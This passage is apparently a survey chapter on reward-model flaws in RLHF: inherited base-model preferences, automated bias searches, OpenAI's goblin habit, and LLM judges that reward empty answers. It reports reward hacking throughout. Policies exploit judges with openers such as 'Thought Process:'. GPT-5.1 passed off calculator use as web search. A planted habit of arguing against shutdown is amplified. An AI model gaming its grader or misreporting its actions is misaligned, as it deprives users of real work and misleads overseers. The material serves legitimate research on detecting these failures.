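Several words for groups of people scored near the bottom of the rankings. "Homosexuals" received the second-lowest score in the Llama-based model's list, and "blacks" was among the lowest in the Gemma-based model's list. Christian and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of harmlessness training. If such words appear mostly in answers that labelers rejected as hateful, the reward model can learn to penalize the words themselves.

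In searches for two- and three-token answers, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both "the greatest thing ever" and "the worst thing ever", which also supports this explanation. If the model had simply learned hostility toward Jews, it would have scored the word highly as an answer to the second question. Low scores on both suggest that it penalizes any mention of the group, which could teach a policy to avoid the subject even when a user asks about it in good faith.

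The researchers also compared the reward models with people, using data from EloEverything, a website where users see two topics from Wikipedia and choose the one they rank higher. The data covered about 7,500 topics and 1.8 million comparisons. Users placed "Black people" at about 203rd, while the reward models placed it at 6,591st on average. The users were volunteers who also saw pictures, so their ranking is only a rough standard. Overall, a reward model agreed with the users on the order of about 64 percent of topic pairs, and with another reward model on about 78 percent.

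### Tracing the difference to pretraining

For the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues replaced the anecdote about "love" and "freedom" with a broader measurement. Psychologists distinguish agency, which concerns individual goals, from communion, which concerns relationships. An existing dictionary lists words for each, such as "success" and "freedom" for agency and "family" and "friendship" for communion. The researchers scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

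On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, which shows that the models were responding to the question and not just favoring certain words regardless of it. The effect was medium-sized. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, averaging 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 and 0.

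If these preferences come from the base models, the base models should show them too. Language models don't output rewards, so the researchers ranked 82 nouns by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each as an answer. They found the same split between agency and communion in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions, so the split predates any preference training.

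They also expressed the difference between the two models as a reward, using the formula for DPO's implicit reward, which works for any two models. If p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's, then log q − log p is, up to scale and a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama through training.

Used directly, this ratio gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever write. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a hundred million, the log ratio is 9.2, although the token has no practical importance. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

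score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

The weighted score of the irrelevant token is about 0.00000005. A word with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5 has a log ratio of only 2.3 but a weighted score of 0.63. The researchers checked the measure by training a copy of Gemma to favor ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". All ten ranked at the top by weighted score.

In a comparison of the original models, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion). The gap mostly grew with model size, so using larger base models may not reduce the problem. The paper does not identify what in the two families' pretraining caused the difference.

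A preference inherited from a base model can affect a policy twice, through the starting policy and through the reward model. Malik and colleagues found that PPO worked best when the policy and reward model shared a base model, but both then inherit its preferences. Suppose the starting policy answers "freedom" twice as often as "love", and the reward model scores "freedom" 0.1 higher. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy answers "freedom" 5.4 times as often as "love". The KL penalty cannot correct this, because it pulls the policy toward a starting model with the same preference.

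### How much preference data it takes

To see whether preference training removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. They saved a copy every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on each. When they trained on 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the difference was largest at the first saved copy and shrank over the first four. It stopped shrinking before training was half done.

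They used a second dataset, Unified Feedback, to vary the amount of data, and added reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B. The table also includes models that another group trained by a different method.

| Base models compared | Comparisons used in training | Difference at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely gone |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Remained |
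| Llama and Gemma, other group's method | More than 630,000 | Remained |

More preference data therefore helps, but no single amount is enough for every pair of base models. The Qwen-based models favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and on the Skywork data their gap did not narrow.

The other group's method, in the last row, deliberately preserves the language model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values. The two models that ranked "love" and "freedom" first in 2025 were trained with this kind of method, so the best-known example may overstate how much of those values ordinary training preserves. The other rows may also overstate how hard the bias is to remove, because the researchers used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Updating all the weights might have changed the models more.

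### Why a score gives no reasons

The reward models' scores alone could not have revealed these preferences, because comparing scores shows which answer a model rates higher but not why. A score of 3 might reflect accuracy, length, a friendly tone or some mixture, and two answers can receive the same score for unrelated reasons.

Access to the weights does not solve this problem. The final layer computes the score from thousands of internal numbers, most of which have no clear meaning on their own. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* that developers then struggle to tell whether the model has learned human values or is exploiting spurious correlations in its data. They may find out only after a policy has learned the wrong behavior, as in the production case in the next section. Written grading criteria, covered in a later section,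 at least make the intended standard readable.

A simple way to look for the reasons behind a reward model's scores is to label the properties of many answers and estimate how much each property adds to the reward. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this for a 435-million-parameter reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label each dialogue for 19 features and a regression to estimate each feature's effect on the reward. Other features being equal, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text. In an earlier version of the reward model, trained without HH-RLHF, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text.

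The trained model still disagreed with the human label on 26 percent of the HH-RLHF pairs, although it had trained on them. Some of these disagreements probably came from labeling errors. Where both versions of the reward model disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label only 34 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent where both versions agreed with it. The method's main limitation is that the researchers chose the 19 features in advance, so the regression could not reveal a preference for triple spaces, for example, unless they had included spacing as a feature.

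### Searching for biases automatically

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models propose the features instead. They studied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the same top-ranked reward model that later scored gibberish higher than GPT-5's answers.

The search begins with a set of prompts on one topic. Several language models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads the answers with their scores and suggests properties that might explain the high scores. For each suggested property, a rewriting model produces two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, only in that property. The property counts as a bias if the reward model scores the version with it higher on average while an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the version without it. The search keeps the most promising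 suggestions, generates variations of them and repeats the test.

Across 20 topics, the method produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which replicated on new prompts. In the strangest, the reward model gave higher rewards to answers to political questions when they had triple spaces between words. A typo in one sampled answer had led to the suggestion that the model rewarded spelling errors. It did not, but a later variation, extra spacing, raised the average reward by 0.91.

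A more worrying preference was for invented details in answers to questions about events that never happened. The search found that the reward model favored invented quotations from officials, so Wang and colleagues tested invented details in general. Adding them raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93 percent preference under the Bradley-Terry model. The LLM judge preferred the version with invented details only 16 percent of the time. The reward model's preference may help explain why Wen and colleagues' policies learned to defend wrong answers with made-up evidence.

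The search probably missed other biases. It found candidates in only 7 of the 20 topics and can start only from properties that appear in the sampled answers. When the researchers planted known biases in a reward model, the first step of the search detected them best when only some of the sampled answers had the property. They tested only one family of reward models. They also note that a policy may never learn some of these habits, such as writing triple spaces, because a normal starting model hardly ever produces them.

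Because of how bias is defined, the search also misses any fault that the judge shares with the reward model, such as a preference for longer answers. It would also miss most of what Christian and colleagues found. Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a mistake, so a judge is unlikely to flag a reward model that favors one of them.

### Looking for features inside the network

Other researchers examine the reward model's internal activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates them into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder learns by reconstructing the original activations from the active features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept that a person can name.

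Zhang and colleagues built an autoencoder into the reward model itself. They cut a Llama 3 model at its middle layer, inserted the autoencoder and computed the reward directly from its features:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M,

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its weight. For the 8-billion-parameter model, M is 65,536, and at most 192 features are active for any answer. Developers can list the features that contributed to a score, and they can change a weight to make one count for more or less. When the researchers adjusted the weights of some safety features, scores on the targeted data shifted as intended, with little change elsewhere.

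The feature names are less reliable than the arithmetic. GPT-4o wrote them after reading passages that activated each feature, and some features were active too rarely to name. A name can also be too broad to show what the model rewards. For example, one feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, so the model could be rewarding correct calculations or merely text that looks technical.

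Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, used an autoencoder to find safety features in existing reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They took the features that differed most between preferred and rejected answers, had GPT-4o rate their relevance to safety, and kept 32. They used these features to find the training pairs that taught safety most strongly. Reversing the labels of a small share of those pairs and retraining made the reward model much worse at safety but barely affected its chat performance. This is good evidence that the features track something the model learns from. However, the GPT-4o step discarded features that separated preferred answers from rejected ones but were unrelated to safety, which are the spurious features a developer auditing a reward model would most want to see.

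An autoencoder can also help detect when wording has changed a reward model's preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o replaced influential words in two full answers with synonyms until the reward model reversed its preference. For the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1, a classifier using the raw internal values distinguished the altered pairs from the originals with 51 percent accuracy, which is close to chance. Its accuracy was 95 percent when it used the autoencoder's features.

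Correcting the reward model's preferences was harder. For the same reward model and dataset, a learned correction restored the right preference in 81 percent of pairs where the attack had added a misleading phrase such as "This response is helpful and safe", but in only 21 percent of the reworded pairs. An added phrase activates a few specific features, while rewording affects a wider range of them.

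These methods have not yet replaced simpler tests. Wang and colleagues also tried to find biases with sparse autoencoders and had less success than with their search.

### Testing explanations by rewriting answers

A language model can easily write a plausible explanation of why one answer scored higher than another, but the explanation may be wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) tests such explanations with counterfactuals, which are answers edited to change one property. If a friendly tone explains the difference in scores, adding friendliness to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that score.

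They trained a language model to write explanations that pass both tests. Across three reward models, 38 to 48 percent of its explanations passed, compared with 35 to 38 percent for GPT-4o's and 19 to 23 percent for an older method that used a fixed list of properties. More than half of the best system's explanations failed at least one test. Some may have failed because the rewriting model made a poor edit, but a developer can't assume that any single explanation is correct.

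Patterns across many explanations are more useful. He et al. identified six suspicious preferences in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including preferences for padding, overly assertive wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. To teach the model to ignore these properties, they added them to rejected answers, kept the original labels and trained it further. Its score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2, so most of the improvement came from the additional training itself.

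### What one-word answers can show

People rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing in one word, and labelers compare full answers, so preference training provides little signal for changing a reward model's scores for isolated words. The base model's influence may therefore persist in one-word answers but be much weaker in long answers, which the labels do cover. A long answer can also discuss both love and freedom, and its accuracy and clarity may affect its score far more than either word. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how their findings carry over to actual RLHF.

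Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise or lower the reward. One of the highest-scoring answers to "What is the best thing ever?" was an ungrammatical string that praised "authentic Love". In their 2026 paper, they cite these searches as preliminary evidence that the one-word results generalize. But the searches used the small Gemma-based model, so they cannot show whether Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models also differ on longer answers. The optimized strings are also no closer to normal writing than single words are.

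The tests on full answers show that reward models' hidden preferences extend beyond single words, since the models also respond to invented details, padding and changes of wording. But none of those tests compared reward models that differed only in their base model, and neither Oxford study trained a policy to see whether its advice changed.

There is strong evidence that base models measurably affect the reward models built on them, but the evidence is weak on how much this changes what a chatbot tells its users. Researchers could test this using the rewriting method of Wang and colleagues. They could write pairs of full answers to a question such as whether to move abroad for a job, one stressing independence and the other family ties, and score both with the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on identical data.

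## The reward signal behind GPT-5's goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces the habit to one reward signal. The company first noticed the habit while checking GPT-5.1 for verbal tics, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

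The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of them, Nerdy, described a "playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The playful prompt could explain some of that difference, but goblin mentions seemed to increase from one release to the next, and OpenAI suspected that something in the personality training was responsible.

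### Comparing answers to the same task

During reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to the same task. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. Keeping the task fixed matters because answers to requests for fantasy stories might both mention goblins more often and earn high scores for unrelated reasons.

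The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited. This figure counts datasets, so it does not measure how large the preference was. OpenAI did not say whether the signal came from a scalar reward model or an LLM judge, so it is unclear whether the preference started with human labels, a written description of the personality or the grader's own pretraining.

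### From one personality to the others

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared in answers written without that prompt. Staff therefore tracked goblin mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that both rose by nearly the same relative proportion. A model uses the same weights for every answer, so an update that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

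Goblin mentions can grow by the same factor with and without the Nerdy prompt and still be far more common with it. A tenfold increase, for example, might take them from 1 in 100 answers to 1 in 10 with the prompt, and from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 without it. In the released models, the relative growth also differed between personalities. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881 percent for Nerdy, 737 percent for Quirky, 265 percent for Friendly and 64 percent for the default personality, and fell for Efficient and Professional. The prompts probably account for part of this difference, since goblins rarely fit in professional prose.

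In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions by training small models to mention goblins under one system prompt and testing them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0 percent of its answers under that prompt and 39.4 percent under the others. When the training prompt was one called Playful Mentor, the difference was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

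They repeated the experiment with 15 training prompts, four behaviors and two models, for a total of 120 trained models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their state with no system prompt. The farther a prompt moved the activations, the less the trained behavior spread. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

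By this measure, most goblin mentions should have occurred under a personality as distinctive as Nerdy, and in ChatGPT two thirds of them did. However, earlier training can make a behavior spread more widely beyond the prompt it was trained under. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under other prompts. After the goblin training, the sycophancy spread more widely, and the difference between the training prompt and the rest fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Commercial models go through many such stages. But the goblin models learned by imitating answers that always contained the word "goblin", whereas OpenAI's models learned from a reward that only tended to favor it.

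Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy that adds a KL penalty only to answers written without a system prompt. The model can then change freely under the training prompt but has to stay close to its old behavior elsewhere. For Qwen3-4B, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 percent without reducing them under the training prompt. They tried a version in reinforcement learning too, on programming problems with a grader the model could exploit.

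| Method | Correct solutions | Answers that tricked the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
| Penalty without a system prompt only | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The method preserves whatever the starting model does by default. If that model already talks about goblins, the penalty protects the goblins too.

### Into the next model's training data

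GPT-5.5 was in that position. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that begins when training rewards a playful style and some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word. The model then uses the word more often in the answers it writes during reinforcement learning. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on them uses the word even more readily. After that, removing the original reward no longer removes the habit.

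A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, although most mentions of frogs were justified.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. Although it never launched with a Nerdy personality, its goblin mentions rose above those of GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had produced it. It is weaker evidence of how GPT-5.5 picked up the habit, which could have come from the fine-tuning examples, the reward signal or both.

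OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). The instruction suppresses the habit without changing the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users turn the instruction off.

### A habit that anyone could count

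The goblins did little harm, and a simple text search could find them. The forum essay *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that most rewards that leak from one condition into others would be harder to spot, because they would change how often a model uses a tool, how it formats answers or how confident it sounds. A reward that slightly favored confident answers, for example, would leave no distinctive word to search for. The essay also claims that such hidden leaks are much more common than visible ones, but this is a guess and would be hard to check, since nobody can count undiscovered cases.

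The goblins were hard to trace from outside OpenAI. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of prompting five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, shortly before OpenAI's explanation appeared. When asked ten times each what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the three newer models never did. The article treated the results as evidence against RLHF as the cause, then added a correction when OpenAI published its post. The sample was too small. A word that appears in one answer in 1,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a hundred answers. LM Arena, a site where users compare models, could see goblin mentions rise in its own traffic.

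GPT-5.1 also had a less visible habit of sometimes using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, a form of reward hacking that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to find such habits before launch. The company takes recent conversations, removes identifying details, has the new model rewrite the last answer, and searches the results for new kinds of misbehavior. In tests on past releases, this method would have caught calculator hacking before release, though it cannot measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

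In about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, OpenAI identified only one new kind of misalignment, calculator hacking. During the same months, references to goblins were becoming more common across that series of models. An audit for misbehavior can miss a new preference that breaks no rule, much as the launch tests for GPT-4o missed flattery because none of them measured it.

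### When the judge has no taste for the word

OpenAI's comparison doesn't show whether the Nerdy reward favored goblins themselves or playful answers that happened to contain them. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that the second kind of preference is enough to spread a habit.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model so that its good answers tended to contain the word "AI". For prompts with the phrase "can you", half of the training examples were helpful, safe answers that used "AI" constantly, and the other half were bad answers without it. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4.1 ranked each prompt's four answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

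In 41.21 percent of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", while in 0.12 percent only the rejected answer did. But when GPT-4.1 compared two answers with similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4 percent of the time. Human annotators who picked the best and worst answers produced a similar imbalance, 36.05 percent against 1.31 percent.

A preference label records which answer won but not why, so the reward model learned to reward the word "AI" as well as quality. On new pairs with similar content, it scored the answer with "AI" higher 76.9 percent of the time. Training against it with PPO raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19 to 100 percent, and DPO did the same. The answers also got better, so a developer who checked only their quality would have thought the run had succeeded. The KL penalty did almost nothing to prevent this because Hahm and colleagues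 set β to 0.001. The reward model scored answers with "AI" 0.61 higher on average, and at the theoretical optimum, that gap multiplies the odds of an answer with "AI" over one without it by e⁶¹⁰.

The bad answers in this experiment were extreme, since many told users to do something harmful. Hahm and colleagues therefore varied how much better the answers with "AI" were and measured the effect with best-of-n.

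| Quality advantage of answers with "AI" | Only preferred answer has "AI" | Only rejected answer has "AI" | Share with "AI", one sample | Share with "AI", best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 41.21% | 0.12% | 20% | 60% |
| Slight | 22.56% | 0.66% | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Negligible | 5.74% | 9.21% | – | No increase |

Best-of-n also amplified nine more worrying habits, including praise for Tesla, sexist claims and arguments against shutting the AI down. In every case, the researchers had planted the link between the habit and good answers. They leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. "Tampering" here does not require the model to intend to influence anything.

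Replacing the reward model did not help. Hahm and colleagues tried four public ones, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. On pairs with similar content, the Skywork model scored the answer with "AI" higher only 24.2 percent of the time. Among the policy's own answers, however, those with "AI" received an average reward of −6.3, compared with −37.4 for those without, because the answers with "AI" were better. Best-of-n selection with this reward model still increased the use of "AI".

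OpenAI's method of comparing outputs with and without a word would have wrongly flagged the Skywork model as biased toward "AI". A rewriting test, like those in the previous section, could show whether the goblin grader rewards the word itself by scoring the same answer with and without the creature. Developers can fix a grader that does, but if the word only tends to appear in good answers, they have to change the answers, for example by filtering the training data. OpenAI fixed the grader and also filtered the data.

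Biased preference data can also affect a model that never had the habit, which resembles what may have happened to GPT-5.5. Hahm and colleagues trained two other small models, in which "AI" had no link to quality, against reward models fitted to the biased pairs. The share of answers with "AI" rose from 10.0 to 21.4 percent in one and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent in the other, much smaller increases than in the original model. In a separate test with best-of-n, mixing 5 percent of biased pairs into ordinary HH-RLHF data amplified the habit about as much as using the biased dataset alone.

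The available defenses limit how much training improves the answers. Hahm and colleagues collected new labels on the trained policy's answers and retrained the reward model, as Gao and colleagues had suggested for overoptimization. By the fifth round, both answers contained "AI" in 64.52 percent of pairs, so the reward model learned less about the word from the labels. The policy's use of "AI" then grew much more slowly, but its answers also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to ignore spurious features, InfoRM and RRM, kept the share of answers with "AI" to at most 59 and 67 percent, respectively. The resulting policies beat the starting model in only 64 and 70 percent of comparisons. A policy trained with a third design, WARM, won more than 90 percent but used "AI" in every answer.

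## AI judges that rewarded empty answers

In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the word "AI" spread along with better answers, but a policy can also learn to earn its reward without answering at all. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run in which this happened and tests how easily other LLM judges can be led to reward empty answers.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

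The judge receives a question, the policy's answer and a reference solution. It outputs "YES" if the final answers match and "NO" otherwise, and the training code converts this output into a reward of 1 or 0. This looks easier than judging an essay because the correct answer is in the prompt.

Developers use a language model for this comparison because simpler programs reject too many correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on mathematics. The checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they accepted only 86 percent of the correct ones on average. A rule-based checker may not recognize, for example, that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same answer.

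### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy on 30,000 questions, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. It replied "Thought Process:" and nothing else to 94.26 percent of them, and "Let's solve this problem step by step." to another 3 percent. The judge marked about 90 percent of these empty replies as correct.

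The run included a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.01. Suppose the starting model would stop after "Thought Process:" once in a million answers. A policy that always did so would have a KL divergence of about 13.8 and therefore a penalty of 0.14, while the judge gave it an average reward of about 0.9.

### How often judges accept nothing

Zhao and colleagues next submitted ten empty answers to a range of judges. Some were just a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were openers such as "Solution", including translations into Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table shows each judge's average acceptance rate across the ten answers. The last column gives the highest rate for any single answer on any dataset.

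| Judge | General questions | Open-domain reasoning | Grade-school math | High-school math | Olympiad math | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
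| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 6.1% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 87.0% |

The highest acceptance rate matters more for training than the average, because a policy can exploit a single empty answer that the judge often accepts. General-Verifier, a model built specifically to check answers, accepted "Solution" for 0.1 percent of the olympiad problems but "Thought process:" for 87 percent. On grade-school math, GPT-4o accepted a comma 0.3 percent of the time, a blank space 35.9 percent and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6 percent.

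Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem, because Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on 500 normal answers agreed closely with those of human experts (Cohen's kappa of 0.88).

Larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting empty answers. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts on normal answers were close to random. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters judged normal answers well and accepted fairly few empty ones, but the acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's answer. In support of this explanation, removing the question from the prompt cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers from 87.6 percent to zero on grade-school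 math and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on high-school math. The rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on open-domain reasoning, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason before giving a verdict and took a majority vote over five verdicts. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B rewarded empty answers to general questions from 51.4 to 5.3 percent, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate on grade-school math from 12.8 to 87.6 percent. Because the changes were combined, the separate effect of each is unknown.

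The rates also depend on the test. When Huang and colleagues used different questions, prompts and meaningless answers, Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2 percent of those answers on average. A developer therefore has to test a judge with the exact prompt that training will use. The proprietary models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates may not apply to current models.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys more recent work suggesting that the weakness is widespread. In one study, researchers searched a judge's own output probabilities for tokens that would fool it, and raised false-positive rates above 90 percent for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Those rates are an upper bound. More realistic additions to an answer fooled Llama-based judges 27.5 to 58 percent of the time, and Qwen- and Gemma-based judges at most 23 percent of the time. Combining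 judges may help less than expected, since another study found that nine frontier judges made such similar errors that they were equivalent to about two independent votes.

### From a rare error to a collapse

An unchanged judge's error rate can go from low at the start of training to very high at the end, because the policy changes which answers it grades. Suppose that 999 of a policy's 1,000 answers are real attempts, and 30 percent of those are correct. The judge accepts 90 percent of correct attempts and 2 percent of wrong ones. The remaining answer is an opener with nothing after it, and the judge accepts such answers 95 percent of the time. The judge then accepts 2.1 percent of all wrong answers, including the opener, and a random sample of a few hundred answers would probably contain no openers.

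A real attempt receives an average reward of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.284, and an opener receives 0.95. Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by the exponential of its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The odds of an opener over a real attempt then grow by a factor of e^(0.95 − 0.284) = e^0.666, or about 1.95, per round.

| Round | Answers that are only an opener | Average reward | Truly correct answers | Wrong answers accepted |
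|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.28 | 30% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 0.30 | 29% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 44% | 0.58 | 17% | 51% |
| 15 | 96% | 0.92 | 1.3% | 92% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.95 | 0.05% | 95% |

The example holds the accuracy of real attempts at 30 percent. In practice that accuracy would improve too, but each new problem needs its own solution, while the same opener works on all of them. The policy can also discover an opener easily, since many normal answers begin with one and it only has to stop there.

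Whether the error spreads depends on how much reward real attempts receive. If the judge accepted the opener only 25 percent of the time, real attempts would receive more reward and training would eliminate the opener. But on problems so hard that only 2 percent of attempts are correct, an attempt receives less than 0.04 on average, and even an opener that works 5 percent of the time receives more.

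Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a general condition for a simpler case, in which the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer and J the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its rate for wrong ones. Then p changes during training at the rate

−η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and a noisier judge only slows this down. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. As in natural selection, whatever earns more than average becomes more common. Experiments on Python programming with artificially corrupted rewards showed the same reversal at J = 0.

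In the opener example, J falls from 0.88 at the start, which looks safe, to about −0.05 at the end. A single figure for J does not show the danger when one rare kind of wrong answer is far more likely to pass than the rest.

Gupta and Joshi summarize controlled experiments that confirm how much this difference matters. When researchers flipped the rewards for 40 percent of questions at random, a policy still reached 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent without noise. In a separate set of arithmetic tasks, accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent when a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". A similar flaw that worked only half the time did not cause such a drop, because exploiting it earned the policy too little reward.

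Whether a run collapses also depends partly on chance. In another experiment in the survey, researchers trained a model against an LLM judge ten times with different random seeds. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, and the behavior was established within about 170 steps.

Huang and colleagues observed a collapse that took longer. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to recognize correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which raised its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. After about 450 training iterations, the policy's reward jumped while GPT-4o's ratings of its answers fell. The policy had begun to submit single symbols such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. Before fine-tuning, the judge had accepted 23.6 percent of empty symbols in a direct test but had not caused a collapse. They suggest that their policy was too weak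 to exploit that flaw, so a judge that seems safe with one policy might fail with a stronger one.

### Retraining the judge

Blocking known openers would not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the ones they had tested, and judges marked many of these as correct answers too. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." as a correct answer to half of the grade-school problems.

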